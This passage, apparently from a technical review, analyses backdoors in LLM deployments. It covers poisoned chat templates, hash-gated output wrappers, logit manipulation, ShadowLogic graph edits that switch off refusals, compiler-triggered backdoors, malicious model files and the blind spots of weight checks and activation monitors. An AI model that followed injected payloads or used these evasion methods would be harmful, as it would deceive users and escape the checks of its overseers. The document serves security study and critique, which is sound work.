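Qwen3-8B's rate of 0.192 on AgentDojo is less than a third of either other model's. Fogel and colleagues call this an execution artifact of how the model reasons before acting, not a safety property. They found three main causes for the failed attacks. In about 46% of them, the model's reasoning covered only the user's task and not the payload. In 28%, the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning and never requested a tool. In 15%, it tried to follow the payload but added extra digits to the attacker's account number, which repeated the same digit. The remaining 11% or so have no stated cause. The team reports that explicit refusals were rare.

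The wrong account numbers look like an accident. Counting those runs as successes would raise the success rate from 19% to about 31%. Also counting every run that hit the token limit, which is generous to the attacker, would raise it to about 54%, still below the other two models' rates. Most of the remaining gap comes from runs in which the model focused on the user's request.

Whether that is an artifact depends on what counts as a safety property. The user in those runs was protected, but the model hadn't recognised an attack, and a differently worded instruction might have worked. The comparison was also unequal, because Mistral-8B and GPT-OSS-20B received a payload with the tool call already written out, while Qwen3-8B had to work out the call itself. Fogel and colleagues expect that giving Qwen3-8B a ready-made payload would close much of the gap, but they don't report testing this.

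The other experiments give mixed evidence. When the payload asked for wrong answers to factual questions, the smaller Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% correctly, by far the best result of the eighteen models. That task involved no tools and no account number to garble. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both included the attacker's visible web address every time, so they don't ignore the payload's instructions in general. Perhaps they comply less readily when the instruction conflicts with what the user wants.

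Qwen3-14B, however, obeyed in all four purchases. The template file in that demonstration has "nothink" in its name, which suggests that the team had switched off the model's reasoning. The payload also spelled out the action. Because model size, reasoning and payload all differed from the AgentDojo test, we can't tell which of them mattered. Running one Qwen3 model on the same tasks and payload, with reasoning on and then off, would test the team's explanation directly.

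### Defences against text from outside

The team tested four of the prompt-injection defences that come with the two benchmarks. One of them, AgentDojo's spotlighting with delimiting, puts markers around text from tools and adds an instruction not to obey any instructions between them. It had no measurable effect on the template attack.

The order of events explains why. The agent program assembles a list of messages, and the defence marks the tool results in that list before the payload has been added. The inference engine then runs the template, which adds the payload to the system message, outside the markers.

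Spotlighting helps somewhat against the attack it was designed for. In tests reported in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, GPT-4o under attack completed 66% of AgentDojo's user tasks with spotlighting and 61% without it. Newer models may need less help. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's own attack, hidden in data, failed against every model tested, in 40 runs each. Those agents had a set of rules in the system prompt, and they did act on other planted texts. The result doesn't apply to a poisoned template, because the template can put its instruction in the system message alongside such rules.

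The three defences from Agent Security Bench also work by adding text to the prompt. Delimiters mark off the user's request, instructional prevention adds a direction to ignore any instructions other than the user's, and the sandwich defence repeats the user's task after a tool's result. The figures are attack success rates with the backdoor triggered.

| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Instructional prevention | Sandwich |
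|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.830 | 0.787 | 0.362 | 0.820 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.335 | 0.295 | 0.235 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.158 | 0.115 | 0.175 | 0.163 |

Only instructional prevention made a large difference, and only for Mistral-8B. With this defence in place, the agent still used the attacker's tool in more than a third of triggered runs, and its success on legitimate tasks in the benign test fell to zero.

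Prompt-level defences that give the model instructions of their own can counter a payload that the template itself writes, because the model reads those instructions together with the payload and may give them more weight. Instructional prevention more than halved Mistral-8B's rate in this way, although the trade-off was absurd. Fogel and colleagues' conclusion that prompt-level defences cannot reach such a payload is therefore too strong for this kind of defence, though it holds for filters that inspect or mark incoming data.

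All four defences rest on the assumption that the danger comes from outside and that the system message is trustworthy. A poisoned template violates that assumption, so their poor results are unsurprising. These results are little evidence of how well a check on the rendered prompt would work. Such a check would run after the template and could read the payload as plain text whenever the trigger was present.

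## How can code that runs after generation change the answer?

Code that runs after generation edits the finished text directly, so it works whichever model wrote the text, whereas a poisoned template works only if the model follows the template's instruction.

### What each step can change

The table lists the usual steps after generation, each with a harmless change that someone could make in the cooking app.

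| Step | Ordinary purpose | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Converting tokens to text | Look up the text for each token number | Show "nine" where the model chose "eight" |
| Trimming | Remove end markers and reasoning passages | Also remove the last sentence of the answer |
| Formatting | Add headings, links and bold type | Put one brand of saucepan in bold |
| Filtering | Withhold unsuitable text | Withhold every answer about eggs |
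| Adding notices | Append a disclaimer or a source | Append a different disclaimer |
| Parsing tool requests | Turn the model's text into an action | Search for duck eggs instead of hen's eggs |

The model produces only token numbers. The conversion at the top of the table uses the tokenizer's files to turn those numbers into text, so editing the files can change the answer. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) describes how researchers at HiddenLayer changed a single string in a configuration file. The change replaced legitimate commands with malicious ones and could make an agent leak credentials, while the weights stayed the same.

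Post-generation code can also use a trigger that isn't available to a template. A template runs before the model has written its answer, whereas this code has both the question and the answer. Write *y* for the model's text, *C* for the condition and *r* for the change. The altered code is then:

*g*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*g*(*y*)), if *C*(*x*, *y*) holds

*g*′(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*y*), otherwise

The condition could be that the answer mentions an omelette, or that today is Sunday. An intermediary could apply the same rule.

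Code that replaces the exact phrase "eight minutes" with "nine minutes" will miss "8 min". If the answer goes on "so start at 7:52 for breakfast at 8:00", those times will still be eight minutes apart and contradict the new figure. A model that follows a template's instruction can write the whole answer to fit nine minutes.

Many apps also display the answer while the model is still writing it. Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, explains that developers can write their own code to receive tokens as the model generates them. This code can easily add a banner before the first word. To replace a phrase, it must hold text back until the whole phrase has arrived, and to reorder a list, it must wait for the whole list.

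### Changing the choice of words during generation

Custom code can also change the scores, or logits, from which the engine calculates probabilities before it chooses each token. Hugging Face's library and vLLM both accept such code. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, the usual purpose is to steer the model towards a desired kind of behaviour.

For a token with score *z*, the odds that the engine picks it in a random draw are:

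odds = exp(*z*) / (sum of exp(score) over all the other tokens)

Adding *b* to this one score multiplies the token's odds by exp(*b*). Suppose the model gives "nine" a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the code adds 2.5 to its score, the odds rise about twelvefold, to roughly 3 to 1, and the probability becomes about 75%. A large enough addition makes the token practically certain.

There are good reasons to change token scores. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* mentions custom constraints, such as keeping the output in a required format. Hugging Face's library watermarks text by marking a random portion of the tokens as "green" and adding a small amount to their scores, 2.5 in the guide's example. A detector can later check whether a text contains more green tokens than a human writer would likely use. The code influences words throughout the text, but a reader probably wouldn't notice.

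*Strategic Deflection* (2025) describes how attackers can use the same access to change the scores and force particular tokens, which can override a model's safety training.

A change at this stage combines features of a template backdoor and a post-generation edit. The code can force a word whether or not the model would have chosen it. The model then continues from that word, so the rest of the answer can adapt. If the code forces the cooking app's answer to begin with "Environ", the model will probably carry on in French. Replacing the first word after generation would leave the rest in English.

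*When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025) points out that real attackers can usually change only the prompt. That limit applies to outsiders who send messages to somebody else's model, but not to someone who supplies the software. The supplier still needs the operator to turn the code on. With vLLM, the operator can name the custom code when starting the server, and according to NVIDIA, SGLang requires the operator to set a flag.

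A model repository can include its own generation routine. Hugging Face's *custom_generate_example*, a harmless demonstration, replaces the Transformers library's routine with a simplified one that prints its own message. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, users must set `trust_remote_code=True` before the library will run such a routine.

The decoding settings saved with a model can change an answer without any custom code. For example, a low length limit could cut an answer off after "Boil the egg for eight minutes, then cool it in".

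### A banner behind two checks

Arif and colleagues tested a wrapper that changes the model's output after generation by putting a banner in front of it. On classification tasks, the wrapper instead puts "Maybe" before the model's label. It makes these changes only if two checks both succeed, so the team calls the design a conjunctive gate.

Both checks use hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the text.

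The wrapper check covers the whole program. The wrapper reads its own text, normalises it and computes the hash with SHA-256, a standard function. Normalising removes comments and makes spaces and line endings uniform, so a developer can reformat the file without changing the hash, although renaming a variable or moving a line does change it.

The marker check involves a short string hidden in the wrapper. The program uses HMAC, which computes a hash from a text and a secret key, so someone who knows the marker but not the key can't produce the right value.

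The attacker computes both values in advance and puts them in a metadata file beside the wrapper. They need a separate file, because adding a hash to the wrapper would change the text from which the program computes it. Write *W* for the wrapper, *m* for the marker, *N* for normalisation, *k* for the key, and *a* and *h* for the stored values. The gate opens if:

HMAC(*k*, *m*) = *a* and SHA256(*N*(*W*)) = *h*

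If either equation fails, the user receives the model's text unchanged.

Normalising leaves the marker in place, so if the wrapper's hash is correct, the marker must be where the attacker put it. The marker check therefore confirms only that the program has the right key and that nobody has altered the stored value. The whole condition is met whenever the files are intact and the program has the right key.

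Neither part depends on the user's message. Every user gets the banner with every answer, but only while the program has the key. Because there is no trigger phrase, a tester would see the banner after asking a single question with the key present.

### The four cases

Arif and colleagues compared the full gate with three simpler arrangements. In the table, the banner is the harmless line from the Kitchen App.

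| Case | Rule in the program | Answer to the egg question |
|---|---|---|
| Clean wrapper and metadata | Never add the banner | About eight minutes. |
| Metadata only | Add it if a readable condition in the metadata holds | Recipe help from the Kitchen App. About eight minutes. |
| Wrapper only | Add it if the marker is in the wrapper | Recipe help from the Kitchen App. About eight minutes. |
| Both | Add it if the marker check and the wrapper check succeed | Recipe help from the Kitchen App. About eight minutes. |

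The metadata-only and wrapper-only cases each produce the banner, though they follow different rules from the full gate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the metadata and the wrapper are each harmless until combined, as the name "conjunctive" might suggest. Even in the metadata-only case, the wrapper must already contain code that evaluates the condition and adds the banner.

The comparison is more useful for judging how easily a reviewer could find the change. In the metadata-only case, anyone who opens the metadata can read the condition. In the wrapper-only case, the marker appears in plain form. With the full gate, the metadata contains two strings that look random.

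Arif and colleagues fairly describe the full gate as completely opaque to audits of the metadata, but they go too far in classing the attack as undetectable offline. Hashing hides the condition in the metadata but doesn't encrypt the program, so the wrapper still contains the instructions that compute the hashes and add the banner. A reviewer who read it would find code that checks its own text and then edits the model's answer, which should raise questions in a script that is supposed to format output.

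For the same reason, the key does little to stop other people from activating the change, though the team wants only the original attacker to be able to do so. Anyone with a copy of the wrapper could delete both checks and keep the line that adds the banner.

Arif and colleagues also tested the gate with the marker missing, with the stored HMAC value corrupted and with the wrapper edited. It stayed closed each time, as intended. The last result limits the attack, however, because they expect it to spread when developers copy a demonstration app and adapt it, often with light edits. Any edit to the wrapper beyond comments and spacing switches the banner off, so the attack would reach only developers who left that file essentially unchanged.

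### Who supplies the key?

The published files don't include the key. In Arif and colleagues' design, the program receives it at run time through an environment variable (a value set on the computer outside the program), a local secret or a deployment setting. They say that only the party who wants to open the gate has the key. But in their threat model the victim downloads and runs the files, and they don't explain how the key gets onto the victim's machine.

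None of the obvious ways to get the attacker's secret onto the victim's machine fits the rest of the design. The victim has no reason to have it already. An attacker who could set variables on that machine would already have the access that the gate is meant to make unnecessary. If the installation instructions asked users to set the variable, everyone who read them would have the secret. The program could fetch the secret over the internet, but the paper states that the gate needs no external server.

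The design makes more sense if the attacker runs the application, much as the team did in its demonstration. They put a small web app on Hugging Face Spaces, a service that hosts such apps, and the banner appeared every time. They presumably supplied the key, since the app was theirs. But someone who runs an app controls everything it displays and can add a banner without any hashes. At most, the gate would make the published source code harder to interpret. A developer who copied the files to another server without the key would get ordinary answers.

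An attacker could avoid the problem by leaving out the key, as in the wrapper-only case, which adds the banner just as reliably but is easier to find. Altered wrappers are therefore dangerous with or without the gate, though the claims about secrecy and exclusive control depend on it.

### Fifteen models, one program

Arif and colleagues ran the gate with fifteen models, including Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on seven standard datasets. They obtained these figures before applying any defences.

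| Models | Gate decision correct | Change visible | Mean added delay | 95th percentile of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open language models (6) | 1.00 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.31% | 4.2 ms |
| Vision-language models (5) | 1.00 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.29% | 4.5 ms |
| Closed models (4) | 1.00 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.46% | 5.8 ms |

A decision counts as correct if the program followed the rule the team wrote. The gate reads neither the question nor the answer, so changing the model doesn't affect what the gate checks. Testing fifteen models therefore amounted to running the same program fifteen times. In the template experiments, each of the eighteen models could have ignored the instruction, so testing another one added evidence.

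Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the gate is largely independent of the model. They treat the consistent results as evidence that the mechanism isn't tied to one model family, but anyone could conclude that from reading the code. They also report deterministic activation across 75 configurations. If these are fifteen models, each run in the five settings of their diagnostic test, the gate should have opened in only one setting per model, or fifteen times in all.

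The delay figures are believable because hashing a short file takes very little time. Users would not notice a few extra milliseconds in an answer that takes seconds to generate.

Code that puts a fixed banner before every answer should succeed every time, yet the visibility rate was below 1.00 for eleven of the fifteen models. Arif and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the way the tasks displayed, parsed or filtered the output. However, the banner's success rate was 1.0000 in a separate test of different payloads, and they don't reconcile the two results. If their explanation is right, the software around the wrapper removed or hid the missing banners, and the differences in rate are weak evidence of differences between the models themselves.

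The team also checked whether the answers remained usable by removing the added text on six of the datasets and scoring what was left. Accuracy on news classification was 84.3% with the clean wrapper and 86.0% with the gate. On the other five datasets, accuracy was 0.04 to 0.7 percentage points lower with the gate.

These differences are small, but both wrappers should have scored the same once the added text was removed, because the wrapper acts after the model has finished and the team used settings meant to make the output repeatable. The two sets of answers may have come from separate runs that varied slightly, or from different questions. The seventh dataset, image captions, gave the expected result. The banner lowered the similarity to the clean caption from 1.00 to 0.89, and removing the banner restored it to 1.00.

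The test of different payloads is more informative, because some of these changes depend on what the model has written.

| Change | Success rate | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a banner | 100% | −2.8 points |
| Change a disclaimer | 100% | −5.2 points |
| Emphasise text with formatting | 100% | −0.1 points |
| Reorder recommendations | 17.5% | −21.5 points |
| Reorder sources | 0.5% | −7.7 points |

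Code can add a sentence to any answer, but it can reorder a list only if the answer contains one. Arif and colleagues attribute the low rates for reordering to the datasets, whose answers rarely include lists of recommendations or sources. That seems right, and it means nobody has yet measured how well these changes work in an app where most answers include lists, such as a shopping assistant.

The score changes don't quite fit this explanation. If the code altered only 0.5% of the answers, and both figures cover the same answers, it could lower accuracy by at most 0.5 points, but the score fell by 7.7 points. Either the code damaged many answers that it failed to reorder, or much of the fall had another cause.

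### Is this just malicious software?

A reader could reasonably object that the study describes ordinary malicious software that happens to run beside a language model. A wrapper is a program, and an attacker who gets a victim to run a program can usually do more harm than adding a banner.

Arif and colleagues answer that their attacker has limited privileges. After the victim adopts the files, the attacker can't run arbitrary code or alter the weights, and can do only what the template engine and the wrapper's logic permit. This limit holds for a chat template if the engine confines the template to its language's documented features, but it is hard to see what enforces it for a wrapper.

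The wrapper in the experiment reads files, obtains a key from its surroundings and computes hashes. The team expects attackers to distribute such wrappers as notebooks, software packages and web apps. These programs normally run with the permissions of whoever starts them, so their author could also make them read private files or contact a server. The attacker therefore chooses whether to keep to the limit, unless the deployer runs the wrapper in a sandbox, an environment that blocks such actions. The threat model doesn't require a sandbox.

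Hugging Face's developers treat generation code from a repository like any other unfamiliar program. Their Transformers library used to require permission to run generation code from the company's site, but not to run the same code from a folder on the user's own disk. A 2026 change, *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*, extended the requirement to local folders. Permission is required whatever the code does to the model's answers.

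Arif and colleagues give a better answer in an appendix, where they argue that the files around a model determine much of what users read, including disclaimers, citations and recommendations, while developers treat those files as minor accessories. Users then assume that any change comes from the model itself. A company might carefully verify the weights and then run the demonstration script that came with them without reading it. Arif and colleagues don't claim that conditional code is unique to AI systems or that hashing is new.

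A change to the answer can also be hard to recognise as malicious. Security software typically looks for actions such as stealing passwords or opening unexpected connections. A wrapper that moves one product to the top of a list does neither, and wrappers normally edit text anyway. The team reports that Hugging Face's security system raised no warning about their app, but this is weak evidence that the system would miss a malicious wrapper, because the app only added a harmless banner to its own output.

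The objection is weakest when the attacker adds no code at all. HiddenLayer's altered string and a low length limit are both data that take effect through software the victim already trusts. Someone who refuses to run any script from a repository can still load a tampered tokenizer.

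## What if the change is in the computation graph or the loading code?

Attacks on templates and wrappers leave the model itself, *f* in the earlier formula, as it was. But *f* consists of more than weights. It also includes the computation graph, the list of operations that a program applies to them. With *G* for the graph and θ for the weights:

*f* = *F*(*G*, θ)

An attacker who replaces *G* with *G*′ gets a model that behaves differently with the same θ.

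### A graph inside the file

HiddenLayer, the security company behind the tampered tokenizer, describes a computation graph as a set of connected nodes. Some nodes take the input, others perform an operation such as multiplying two matrices, and others hold the learned weights. In the cooking app, the token numbers for the egg question enter at one end, and a score for every possible next token comes out at the other.

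With GGUF, the engine supplies the graph, so someone who repackages an ordinary GGUF file has no graph to edit. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) files store the graph with the weights so that a model built in one framework can run in another. A separate program, ONNX Runtime, loads the file and performs the operations. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) stress the distinction between file and runtime in *ShadowLogic* because their attack needs no fault in the runtime, which runs an altered graph just as it would the original.

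Suppose someone adds an operation to the cooking app's model that raises the score of "nine" by 2.5 whenever the input contains the token "egg". The app will more often recommend nine minutes. Custom code for changing token scores could do the same, but the operator would have to switch it on, whereas the added operation is active as soon as the operator loads the model file.

### Switching off refusals

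As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. ShadowLogic builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in these activations largely controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. Shifting the activations along that direction can make the model answer.

Schulz and colleagues added operations to two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, that check the prompt for a trigger phrase and apply such a shift if they find it. Write *h* for the activations at some point in the graph, *v* for the shift and τ for the phrase:

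*h*′ = *h* + *v*, if the prompt contains τ

*h*′ = *h*, otherwise

The rest of the graph runs unchanged on *h*′. Because the engine runs the graph once per new token, the added operations also record that the phrase has appeared. The rendered prompt contains no instruction from the attacker, so a developer who printed it would see nothing odd except perhaps the phrase.

The team tested both models on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and to 70% for Llama 3.2. Answers that had taken 400 milliseconds took about 5 milliseconds (1.2%) longer.

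The results don't include the number of requests or the criteria for counting an answer as a success. They also don't include a success rate for the altered models without the phrase. The team reports only that ordinary answers looked the same as before, which doesn't show how reliably the backdoor stays off. A four-way comparison like that of Fogel and colleagues would have shown this.

This backdoor benefits the person who types the phrase, but on their own computer they could shift the activations without hiding anything. The attack therefore matters mainly when somebody else has deployed the file, for example in a company's public chatbot, and the attacker can send it messages. Schulz and colleagues point out that the same method could apply other shifts, including ones that make a model refuse more.

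The edit stores *v* in the file as a new constant, so "unchanged weights" can only mean that the original weights are unchanged. The new numbers act much like weights because the model combines them with its activations. According to the paper's abstract, the attack makes minimal alterations to the model's parameters, but according to its conclusion, the attack doesn't alter the weights at all. Both descriptions are defensible, because the team calculated *v* from the model's activations and left every existing weight alone. Comparing the original weights with the publisher's would show no difference, but the checksum of the whole file would change.

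When HiddenLayer (2024) announced the technique, it claimed that such backdoors persist through fine-tuning. Schulz and colleagues are more cautious in the later paper. They didn't test this on a language model, but infer it from an earlier experiment with an image model that recognised people. The inference is plausible, because fine-tuning normally adjusts weights and leaves the operations in place. But *v* suits a particular set of activations, and enough further training could change how the model represents a refusal.

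In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) used a graph edit to alter tool requests from another Microsoft model, Phi-4. The trigger is the beginning of a web address that the model itself writes inside a tool request. The added operations raise the scores of certain tokens enough to make the model insert the address of the attacker's relay server. The relay records the request and passes it on, so the user receives the right page, and the model's reply mentions only the original address.

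HiddenLayer showed this on video but reported no success rate, and it sells a scanner that detects such edits. Divyanshu's claim that the attack bypasses content filters entirely is overstated, because the relay's address appears as plain text in the tool request, where the agent program could check it against a list of permitted addresses before acting.

### Architectures that outlast their weights

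Researchers first hid backdoors in a network's operations in work on image classifiers. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, added a path from the input image straight to a late layer of the network. A detector on this path outputs zero, or close to it, for ordinary images and a large number for an image with a tiny checkerboard in the corner. With *a* for the layer's normal activations and *d* for the detector:

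*a*′ = *a* + *d*(image)

In the most successful of 50 training runs, the backdoored network correctly sorted 80.2% of ordinary pictures into ten categories, compared with 81.4% for a network without the backdoor. When the pictures included the checkerboard, the backdoored network's accuracy was 10.0%, the same as random guessing.

The detector uses fixed arithmetic and no learned weights, so a victim can train the network from scratch on different data and still have the backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested this with photographs of twelve celebrities. Two older attacks, which store the backdoor in the weights, had no effect after retraining. The network with the altered architecture lost only a little accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it identified everyone as Will Smith when the checkerboard was present. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites a similar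 experiment on a larger image collection. After retraining, an architectural backdoor kept a success rate of 96.2%, while a backdoor in the weights fell below 2%.

The detector had to bypass the learned layers for two reasons. The attacker can't know what those layers will do to the image after retraining. And if the detector sometimes fires on ordinary training images, the learned layers may adapt until they cancel it out.

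Later attacks didn't need to influence training. The method in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) can be added to an already trained image classifier. ShadowLogic also starts from a trained model, so Schulz and colleagues could measure which shift stopped their models refusing. Bober-Irizar and colleagues could make the network fail but couldn't choose its answer, because someone who doesn't know the weights can't predict which answer a disturbance will produce. ShadowLogic, though, probably wouldn't work after the model was retrained from scratch, because *v* would have no particular meaning for the new weights.

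### A backdoor that waits for the compiler

Another recent attack looks like a change to the deployment layer but depends on altered weights. Deployers often speed up a model by quantizing it or by compiling it, which rewrites the graph into an equivalent one that runs faster. The results then differ slightly because computers round after each step. If each step is rounded to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, since both sums round back down, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010.

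Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, edited and fine-tuned models so that these tiny differences grow in the later layers and lead to the attacker's answer, but only if the prompt also contains a trigger. The attacker releases the altered model and never touches the victim's compiler or engine.

The team tested seven models on four tasks, each with two possible answers. The mean success rate was 85.1% with Inductor, PyTorch's compiler, and 61.7% with CUDA Graphs, which records a sequence of operations and replays it. It was 95.4% when the model ran with 8-bit numbers. Backdoors made for Inductor were less reliable in vLLM, where their mean success rate was 55.3%.

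As in the BadTemplate tests, some of these successes would have happened without an attack. The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B gave the attacker's answer to every triggered prompt on the medical task. Comparing the same model with and without compilation is therefore more informative than the success rate alone. On the medical and film-review tasks, the altered models gave the attacker's answer to 86.0% of triggered prompts after compilation with Inductor and to at most 10.5% without it.

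This backdoor is in the weights, although it needs the compiler to activate it. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack's success rate was 63.7% with the altered weights and zero with the original ones. Fine-tuning the later layers on clean examples also cut the mean success rate with Inductor to 0.6%, whereas the architectural backdoors survived complete retraining. Anyone with the publisher's original weights could find the change by comparing them with the downloaded ones. A tester who only ran the model uncompiled would usually see normal answers.

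### When loading a model runs a program

Some altered files make the host computer run the attacker's commands, while the model's answers may stay normal. Llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, had a flaw that allowed this (CVE-2024-34359). OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) reports that versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 ran the chat template from a GGUF file without a sandbox. These templates are written in Jinja, which runs inside Python, so an unrestricted template can reach Python's internals from an ordinary value and use them to start any program on the machine.

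The advisory rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity. Its demonstration only created an empty file, but an attacker could have taken control of the computer. The library used the file's own template if the developer hadn't chosen a format and the library didn't recognise the template as a standard one. It normally wouldn't recognise an altered template.

Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw in May 2024, but the same mistake turned up two years later in SGLang. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the SGLang flaw a severity score of 9.8. The Hacker News (2026) reports that security researcher Stuart Beck found it in the part of SGLang that ranks documents by relevance. The attacker's code runs when a request reaches that part of the server.

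Custom model code is a more direct route. Some repositories include Python code that defines the model's architecture. If a user allows the loading software to run this code, it runs with the user's own permissions. It could contain an architectural backdoor, which changes only the model's output, or ordinary malicious software. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that developers very often copy model definitions from open-source projects, and that even standard architectures exist in several slightly different versions. A reviewer would therefore have trouble telling a deliberate change from a harmless one.

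Loading a file of weights can also run code. PyTorch's traditional format uses pickle, which rebuilds saved Python objects by following instructions in the file. Those instructions can start a program even if every weight is correct. PyTorch has a safer loading mode, but Sen, Longoria and Liu report in *LIMA* that attackers could get around it in versions before 2.6.0.

Sen and colleagues collected 60 published vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI, another program for running models locally. In 25 of them (42%), the attack comes through a malicious model file.

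| What the malicious file can do | Vulnerabilities | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the engine's memory | 11 | llama.cpp |
| Crash or stall the engine | 7 | Ollama |
| Read, write or delete other files, or steal login tokens | 4 | Ollama |
| Run code carried in the template or weight file | 3 | vLLM, llama-cpp-python |

Most of these flaws don't involve templates. A GGUF header gives the number of metadata entries in the file. If that number is four billion, an engine that doesn't check it may try to reserve more memory than the computer has. The team crashed LocalAI with such a file. In llama.cpp, an unchecked number can make the program write outside its own memory, which may let an attacker run commands.

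The team's scanning tool found seven new vulnerabilities, but only four involve model files. The 42% figure covers published flaws in four programs, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone exploits them. Sen and colleagues describe all 25 as taking effect while the model loads, before any prompt. This fits the malformed headers, but llama-cpp-python only read the template during loading and ran it when a conversation began.

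### What a sandbox stops

Jinja's sandboxed environment raises a security error if a template tries to access forbidden parts of Python. Using it fixes the flaw in llama-cpp-python. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* recommends the sandbox and includes a short test that runs a template inside it and reports whether the error occurs.

The egg template causes no error because the sandbox lets templates read messages and add text. Ordinary templates do both, so a sandbox that blocked these operations would break them too. The sandbox restricts what a template can reach on the computer but doesn't check the text it writes. Palo Alto Networks therefore overstates the case when it says developers can use sandboxed rendering to ensure a template is safe for any later task.

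What a template can access also depends on the functions the engine provides. Sen and colleagues found that a template in a LocalAI model's configuration could copy the server's environment variables, which often include secret keys, into the model's answer.

When a model is used in an agent, a template can harm the computer without leaving the sandbox. In the mock purchase, the template only added text, and the agent program ran the script outside the sandbox.

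The table compares the attacks by what the attacker changes and when the change takes effect.

| Case | What the attacker alters | Original weights | Model file | Engine | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template that adds text | Chat template | Same | Changed, if it contains the template | Same | When the template runs on a message with the trigger |
| ShadowLogic | Graph, including a new constant | Same | Changed | Same | When the model processes a prompt with the trigger |
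| Architectural backdoor | Graph, or the code that defines it | Same, or replaced when the victim retrains | Changed, unless the graph is in separate code | Same | When the input contains the trigger |
| Backdoor activated by compilation | Weights | Changed | Changed | Same, but the deployer switches on an optimisation | When the optimised model processes a prompt with the trigger |
| CVE-2024-34359 | Chat template | Same | Changed | Same, with an existing flaw | When a conversation begins |
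| Malicious custom model code | Python code in the repository | Can stay the same | Can stay the same | Same, but it runs the added code | While the model loads |
| Malicious pickle file | Instructions stored with the weights | Can stay the same | Changed | Same | While the model loads |
| Malformed GGUF file | Header or metadata | Can stay the same | Changed | Same, with an existing flaw | While the model loads |

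## Why do the weights show nothing, and how does a trained-in backdoor differ?

If someone repackages a model and changes only its template, an expert who examines the weights will find nothing wrong, no matter how skilled they are or how good their tools are.

### The same weights give the same result

Suppose two deployments of the cooking app use the same weights θ. One has the clean template *t*, and the other has *t*′, which adds "Answer in French." to questions about eggs. Any test *T* whose only input from the deployment is the weights receives θ in both cases, so it gives the same result, *T*(θ).

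It makes no difference how clever the test is. *T* could compute a checksum, subtract the publisher's weights from the downloaded ones or search the numbers for statistical oddities. It could even run the model on thousands of prompts, provided the tester builds those prompts with a separate template. If the test involves chance, its results may vary between runs, but each result is equally likely for both deployments. For a person weighing up these two possibilities:

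odds of *t*′ after the test = odds before × P(result | *t*′) / P(result | *t*) = odds before × 1

The same reasoning covers post-generation code, with *g*′ in place of *t*′.

A checksum covers a whole file, which may contain more than the weights. A GGUF file also contains the template, so editing the template changes the file's checksum. That checksum depends on both θ and *t*, so the argument doesn't apply to it. If a repository stores the template separately, editing the template leaves the weight file's checksum unchanged.

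Even a checksum of everything helps only someone who knows the right value. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum supplied with a malicious file doesn't show that the file is harmless. A repackager can compute one for a poisoned file as easily as for a clean one.

### Where the change does show

The altered template is still on disk as text, and anyone can read it before loading the model. Fogel and colleagues therefore consider template backdoors addressable in principle. When the trigger is present, the attacker's instruction also appears in the rendered prompt.

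The model's activations also differ on that run, because they depend on the text in the prompt as well as the weights. Software that monitors activations while the model runs might detect a payload. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers, called probes, that read activations in models with training-time backdoors. The probes ranked a case of imminent misbehaviour above a normal case more than 99% of the time. According to the paper, a change made to the model's context after release may not produce the same signature, and a template backdoor is such a change.

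However accurate it was, such a monitor also couldn't tell whether somebody had hidden an instruction. The model receives the same text whether the deployer openly writes "Answer in French." in the system prompt or a template adds it in secret, and the same weights and text give the same activations. The monitor might recognise an instruction to steal card details as harmful, but a hidden instruction to recommend one brand of saucepan would look like company policy.

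Altered post-generation code leaves the prompt and the activations the same as in a clean deployment, at least until the changed answer becomes part of the conversation. The table compares each kind of backdoor with a clean deployment that receives the same message.

| | Altered template | Altered post-generation code | Training-time backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Same | Different |
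| Template and code on disk | Different | Different | Same |
| Rendered prompt, trigger present | Different | Same | Same |
| Activations, trigger present | Different | Same | Different |
| Answer the user sees, trigger present | Different, if the model obeys | Different | Different, if the backdoor works |

### How training stores a backdoor

To train a backdoor into the weights, an attacker needs a clean set and a poisoned set of examples. The clean set pairs ordinary questions with good answers, while the poisoned set pairs questions that contain the trigger with the answers the attacker wants. For the cooking app, the clean set might contain questions about rice with English answers, and the poisoned set might contain questions about eggs with French answers.

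Training relies on a loss *L*, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the answer in the example. Write *f*<sub>θ</sub> for the model with weights θ. In the BadTemplate paper, Wang and colleagues give the standard objective, which in slightly simpler notation is:

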